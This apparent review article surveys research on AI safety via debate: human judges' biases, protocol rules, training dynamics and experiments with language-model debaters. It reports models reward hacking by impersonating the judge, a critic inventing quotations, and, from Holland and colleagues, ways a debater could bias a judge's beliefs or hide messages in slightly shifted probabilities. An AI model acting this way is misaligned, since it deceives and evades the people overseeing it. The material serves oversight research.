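*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can move human judges when the evidence stays the same. Two language models argued over who was guilty in a short detective story, and the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches were longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies or relied on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for finding the culprit.

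The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied it equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and to the other side, so the shift was due to the rhetoric rather than to which side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the result doesn't describe typical rhetoric. The result is more relevant to trained debaters, who would also keep whatever persuades the judge.

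Debate can still correct people who start out wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weighted voting among several judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion was riskier because, in panels without diverse members, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

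These judges had to decide a whole question after a short debate, which is harder than answering the narrow question at the end of a recursive debate. Even so, their error rates of 35% to 42% are far from the zero error assumed in the theorems.

A critic can also make a judge less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined five pairings of language models on code and logic tasks. Debate helped in three, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judges' rate of checking claims fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. If the judge only summarises his speech, an honest Bob gains little from finding a real flaw.

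### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions but nobody knows which. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other. To stop Bob from marking everything, the protocol checks that the classifier marks at most a fraction ε of a sample of questions.

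A list of every marked question would be too long to write down, so a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, acts as the classifier. The protocol asks Cliff about one question at a time and resets him after each, which keeps his answers consistent. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives errors in an ε fraction of the answers. Irving is unsure what happens when their power is limited.

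This rule protects Bob but puts Alice at a disadvantage. Suppose ε is 1% and the samples are drawn evenly from a million possible questions, so Bob may mark 10,000 of them. A debate about 99 papers might use only 99 questions, and he could mark them all. Even an honest Alice with unanimous support would then lose. The commenter Wei Dai made this objection with an example about whether computer programs ever stop running, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, which he does in the version with Cliff.

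The protocol could instead sample from the questions that trained debaters reach. This would make it harder for Bob to concentrate all the permitted errors in one unusual debate. But the assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions would have to hold for this sample too, and debaters may have learned to seek out questions that people get wrong. If people are wrong about only 1% of everyday questions but every debate ends on one of that 1%, they will be wrong in every debate.

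Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested comparing quick answers with those of expert teams who take more time. Another option, from the discussion below *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Irving acknowledged that this sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe. UK AISI now lists a version of this idea for prover-estimator debate among its open problems.

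### Influence that a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the judge is reliable and the verdict is correct, a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A prover that wants the judge to believe neglected maintenance caused the damage can prove the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests poor maintenance. The verdict is right, but the judge is left with an untested belief about who is to blame.

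The model gives a debater a task objective, such as winning, and a latent objective, which covers any other effect of the exchange. The debater looks for the strategy that best serves both while keeping its expected task performance above a set level. It has this choice whenever several strategies would win.

They apply the model to the 2023 protocol for human answers that vary, in which the probability Alice states at each step determines how likely a yes is to be recorded. Suppose she wants to reveal whether a hidden statement is true. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the statement is true or subtracts Δ if it is false.

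By the main theorem, Alice can shift each probability by up to Δ with little effect on the outcome if Δ is below 1/(2,400K), where K measures how sensitive the result is to the human answers. For K = 1, this limit is about 0.04 percentage points. The judge's test allows errors several times larger, so an honest Bob has no reason to stop the debate. If the program would answer yes 90% of the time, Alice wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of debates.

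A second theorem shows that the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T over T steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. This happens because the shifts add up to ΔT extra yes answers, while random variation grows only with the square root of T. With Δ at 1/2,400 and probabilities near one half, 5.8 million steps produce about 2,400 extra yes answers, twice the typical random variation. A person would be unlikely to notice this, but another AI system reading the transcript could. The theorem shows that Alice can send a hidden message, but it doesn't show that the message would mislead anyone.

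Holland and colleagues also describe a case in which the choice between correct answers reveals information. A program searches a long list for any marked entry, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. The program always returns a correct result, but three times out of four that result comes from the half with more marked entries. By searching one half more often, the program could send a message of its own without ever returning a wrong entry.

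As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a drift that persists over the last W steps, even if each report is close enough to pass on its own. For K = 1, a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. Alice then wins at most one debate in 150 if she shifts her reports, but still wins at least three in five if she doesn't. The judge has to do more work, and catching a shift a tenth as large takes a window a hundred times longer. The test also checks only the average error, which Alice could keep at zero by raising her probabilities on odd steps and lowering them on even ones. A reader who knows the pattern could still decode the message. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

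This kind of influence doesn't lower either debater's chance of winning, so a guarantee about payoffs doesn't rule it out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their sketch, which uses further debates to check a finished research paper. Questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims could miss a paper that is true but subtly misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions while it writes the paper reduces this risk somewhat.

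UK AISI is looking for training methods that would make a system choose at random among equally good answers, so that it couldn't use the choice for its own ends. Accepting only answers whose text has a certain fingerprint would rule out most of the alternatives, but a model could keep rewording the answer it wanted until the fingerprint matched.

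## Whether trained debaters reach the positions the theorems promise

The guarantees for honest debaters assume that the debaters already follow a good strategy. A model doesn't have such a strategy when training starts and has to find one by trial and error. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for both a protocol that rewards honesty at equilibrium and training that brings the models close to that equilibrium. If training doesn't bring them close, the theorems are still correct but don't describe the trained debaters.

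### How many debates it takes to notice a lie

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument that is d levels deep and splits each claim into q sub-claims, and only one claim at the bottom is false. Under the simplest recursive rules, Bob picks a branch at random and finds the false claim with probability 1/q^d. Training then has to run about q^d debates before Alice is penalised for lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this case to explain why a positive difference between honest and dishonest payoffs isn't enough. In their own protocol, the difference is on the order of 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d debates give a useful signal. With two-thirds majorities at each of five levels, that is about a thousand debates.

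Even a thousand debates is a lot for one question. Suppose a lie makes Alice lose a debate with probability 1/1,024, and the developer updates her after every 256 debates. About 78% of those batches contain no lost debate, so in them Alice gets the same reward for lying as she would for telling the truth.

The estimate of ρ^d also assumes that a lost debate is easy to distinguish from random variation in the rewards. Detecting a difference Δ between two average rewards takes about (s/Δ)² debates, where s is the standard deviation of a single reward. If Alice loses with probability Δ when she lies and never loses otherwise, s² is about Δ, so detection takes about 1/Δ debates, or ρ^d. But if an inconsistent judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every reward, detecting a difference of 1/1,024 takes about 10,000 debates, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 it takes about 260,000.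 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that language models weaker than the debaters may reason about arguments so poorly that, as judges, they give a very noisy training signal.

### Why Bob should learn faster than Alice

A second difficulty is that both players change during training. In the earlier example, Bob has time to check either the parser or the cache for a bug, but not both. If he checks the cache, Alice learns to hide a bug in the parser. Once Bob learns to check the parser, she learns to hide the bug in the cache. This cycle can continue without Alice ever learning to submit sound code.

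Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which would break this cycle. Bob would learn to check the parser before Alice's next update, and that update would then favour sound code.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly analyses debaters who know how the judge decides and so could work out the right answer without training. In their model, debaters have to learn from verdicts which arguments the judge accepts.

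In each round, the debaters receive a question. One of them, the Proposer, answers yes or no and argues for that answer against the Responder for a fixed number of turns. They see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. For each possible judge, the true answer to a question is the one the Proposer can defend against every reply. Lechner and colleagues count the rounds in which the Proposer gives a wrong answer, and ask whether this number stays below a fixed limit however long the training lasts.

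The first result concerns what the Responder should aim for. Suppose the same question comes up every round and the Proposer has two arguments available. The judge gives the true answer if the Proposer uses the good argument, whatever the Responder says, but repeats what the Responder says if the Proposer uses the bad one. The Proposer doesn't know which answer is true or which argument is good, so it picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and keeps that combination until it loses.

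If the Responder aims to minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because a Proposer with the true answer and the good argument always wins. A Responder that agrees with everything therefore counts as optimal. But with probability 1/4 the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and this Responder lets it win every debate. The result is an average of at least 250 mistakes over 1,000 rounds. A Responder that always contradicts the Proposer reduces the average to at most 1.5.

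Lechner and colleagues measure the Responder by its regret, which is its number of losses minus the number of rounds it could not have won. An honest Responder shouldn't lose reward for failing to refute a correct argument, and regret excludes those losses. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two players' regrets. In practice, a trainer can't calculate the Responder's regret directly, because that requires knowing which debates it could have won.

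Even minimizing regret can be too weak an aim. In another example, the judge accepts the true answer to most questions only if the Proposer guesses an unpredictable argument, so the Proposer loses half of these debates whatever it does. For one special question, the judge always gives the true answer. Answering that question wrongly half of the time does not make the Proposer's worst case any worse, so a Proposer that keeps doing this still counts as optimal. It can be wrong in half of all rounds, whereas two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

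Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperating debaters may be a promising alternative. The example is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a competing Proposer that remembered the first verdict on the special question would also make at most one mistake. The example shows that the worst-case aim allows failure, but competing debaters don't have to fail. A trainer also can't directly reward cooperating debaters for making few mistakes when nobody knows the true answers.

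### When a winning strategy exists but debaters can't learn it

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues prove exactly how many mistakes are unavoidable. They draw a tree that contains every possible move by the debaters and, for each, a verdict and a next question. Let p be a path through the tree T, let H(p) be the sets of true answers that are still compatible with the verdicts along p, and let m(h, p) be the number of answers on p that would be wrong if h were the truth. The debate learning dimension is

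the largest value, over all trees T, of: min over paths p in T of max over h in H(p) of m(h, p).

If the dimension is 3, debaters who don't use randomness make at least three mistakes on their worst sequence of questions and verdicts, and the best such debaters never make more than three. If the dimension is infinite, no such debaters can keep their mistakes below a fixed limit.

One of their examples shows how this can happen even when the Proposer has a winning strategy for every question. Suppose all questions have the same true answer, and each side has two possible arguments. For every question, the judge gives the wrong verdict on one of the four combinations of arguments, and nobody knows which. The Proposer can always win by choosing the argument that isn't part of the faulty combination. But if the debaters choose their arguments by a fixed rule, they could use the faulty combination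 every time. Every verdict is then compatible with both answers, so the debaters learn nothing. If they choose at random, the verdict is right three times out of four, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue.

Additional errors by the judge slow learning considerably. In the same example, suppose the judge gives a wrong verdict in 100 of the first 300 rounds, whatever the debaters say. It is right in three quarters of the other 200, so it is right in only half of the 300 rounds overall. Its verdicts are then no better than coin tosses, and the 100 errors lead to about 150 wrong answers.

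In general, k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k × d, where d now stands for the debate learning dimension. A randomised strategy keeps the average number of mistakes at or below 16kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number is k plus terms that grow more slowly, so the learner's error rate eventually approaches that of the labels. In debate, it may never do so. Even when d is 1, the upper limit of 16k exceeds the number of rounds once more than one verdict in sixteen is wrong, so it no longer restricts the number of mistakes. These results don't limit how much computation the debaters need to choose their moves.

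### Prover-estimator debate with small language models

Guan and Hou used separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, as the prover and the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the two players took their usual turns. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the judge at the end, using several checks and a majority vote.

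Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth iteration, following the advice to let Bob learn faster. The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the true answer (1 or 0). They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

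Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, where random guessing would give 0.5, and its Brier scores kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters had the same problems, and training the largest for 120 iterations took four days.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were nearly all close to 50%. Under the original protocol's rewards, an Alice who knew the truth would easily beat such a Bob, since she could earn 0.5 by saying "too low" about a true claim in the final round. A prover that can't exploit this probably doesn't know which of its own sub-claims are true, which means it fails the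 provability condition.

Guan and Hou say that the agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements mainly support the second description, because the prover barely changed and so can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator. It received only one update in five, or about 20 in total.

They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and say that it isn't just a matter of scale. The experiment can't establish this, because it departed from the theorem's conditions in several other ways:

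- The rewards were different. The estimator learned from the oracle's answers to its sub-claims, while the real protocol consults the judge only about the last one. The prover earned rewards for exposing errors and for reaching correct final answers, not the protocol's weighted sum.
- Nobody checked whether the arguments were stable. Repeating the final check reduces random errors by the judge, but it doesn't make a conclusion less sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. When sub-claims are unrelated to the claim above them, even correct answers to all of them don't settle it.
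- The debates were shallow, and nothing in the experiment measured obfuscation.

Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they had no measure of obfuscation, and they don't think the result refutes the protocol. The result does show that copying the protocol's roles and update schedule isn't enough to make weak models learn the strategies.

### A simpler debate that did improve training

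*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a more successful experiment, with a much stronger model and a simpler game. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

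When Alice trained against the judge without Bob, she learned to deceive it. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text impersonating the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. The difference in peak accuracy with and without Bob is small, but holding accuracy near its peak matters when developers have no true answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

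The researchers trained both players at the same time, using one shared model and a quarter of the usual learning rate. To check for cycling, in which each player adapts to the other's latest strategy without improving overall, they matched earlier versions of Alice against later versions of Bob and vice versa. Both players improved at first and levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling. Stable training therefore doesn't always require extra updates for Bob, at least in a game this short.

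An honest player can still end up in a bad position when the judge favours long answers. In early trials with such a judge and no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, including those Alice had solved correctly. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although they also left Bob less room to explain a real but subtle error.

With a weaker judge that could not reason before answering, Bob learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge, but she also began to use capital letters and accusations. In both settings, the reward influenced the debaters more than their prompts did. Bob learned to look for faults in correct solutions although his prompt told him to confirm them, and Alice learned to give right answers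 even when her prompt told her to give wrong ones.

Another test separated knowing the truth from being able to argue for it. Bob learned reasonably well to classify solutions as correct or incorrect when the researchers trained him on true answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the judge recognises the truth about the final claim.

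This debate had no recursion, so it didn't test the floors in prover-estimator or FBS debate. The paper also discusses a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious objections.

### Honest debaters before human and AI judges

Training rewards honesty only if honest debaters win more often than dishonest ones. Carro and colleagues measured whether they do, using untrained debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development, for example about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics and told each debater which statement to defend. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

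The five experimental conditions had 507 human judges in total, all English speakers without expertise in the topics. They chose a statement before and after reading. One debater always defended the true statement, so the judges' accuracy after a debate is also the honest side's win rate. The last column of the table converts that rate to an average payoff, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Honest side's payoff |
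|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% | −0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% | −0.84 |

Debate helped people, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% when they talked with a single AI adviser instead. Even in debate, the honest side had only a small advantage with human judges. Training that rewarded these verdicts would reward the wrong side in 42% of debates, far above the one in sixteen (6.25%) at which Lechner and colleagues' upper limit stops being useful.

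The results for AI judges varied much more. The high payoffs with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly reflect those models' prior knowledge. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't statistically significant, but Gemma's was, and it left the honest side slightly behind. In the last two rows, the researchers told the judge to hold a false general belief but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The honest side lost most of these debates, although a judge told to hold a belief may not behave like one that actually holds it.

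Judges' confidence helped identify reliable verdicts. In a combined sample, people who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments were made with that much confidence. A developer could train on only those judgments, but debaters might then learn to make judges confident rather than correct.

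These debates don't test an opponent trained to exploit the judge, or an argument with a flaw that nobody can find.

### Why most experiments could not detect obfuscation

Irving complained that the experiments since 2020 were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and the tasks they used support this. Many used QuALITY and hid the passage from the judge, who saw only quotations from it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used this design to compare debaters' skill with judges' accuracy. The design tests whether debaters can supply information the judge lacks. But when both debaters can read the passage, the honest one can usually find the sentence that refutes a lie, so the opponent has little chance to hide a flaw.

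Some experiments also left out recursion. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates in which the judge read one continuous transcript and assessed the whole argument. In this format, the outcome depends less on a single disputed point, and an honest Bob does not have to guess which branch contains the error. However, the update acknowledges that some questions become extremely resource-intensive or even impossible to settle this way.

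In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes also objected to measuring success by a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, because this requires many debates and so forces researchers to keep each one cheap and shallow. Suppose obfuscation makes the honest side lose debates it would otherwise win, reducing judges' accuracy from 90% to 85%. An experiment would need about 680 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Barnes prefers to use well-trained judges and aim for very high reliability, which lets researchers investigate every failure and find out whether a hidden flaw caused it.

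Irving agreed that getting the design right was essential. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for new datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments. Good data is hard to find even for ordinary debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that its researchers abandoned several datasets because machine-generated labels were often wrong, and that the models had already mastered several others. A wrong label makes an honest debater's win look like a loss. If the debaters find every question easy, neither will face an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

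Guan and Hou propose building up to an obfuscation test in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the final checks are reliable and the sub-claims are relevant to the claims they support. They would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, train the prover against a fixed estimator, and then train both together. If that training is stable, they would introduce deep arguments with hidden flaws that take much more effort to find than to create, and measure whether the debate exposes them.

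Brown-Cohen and Irving expect that following their protocol exactly may be too restrictive for practical training. They suggest keeping its main features: the two roles, the reward in each round, the judge's ruling on the last claim, and the Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. Pfau expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to less clear-cut questions even without debate, so he thinks the practical value of debate also depends on how much it costs to make that transfer more reliable.
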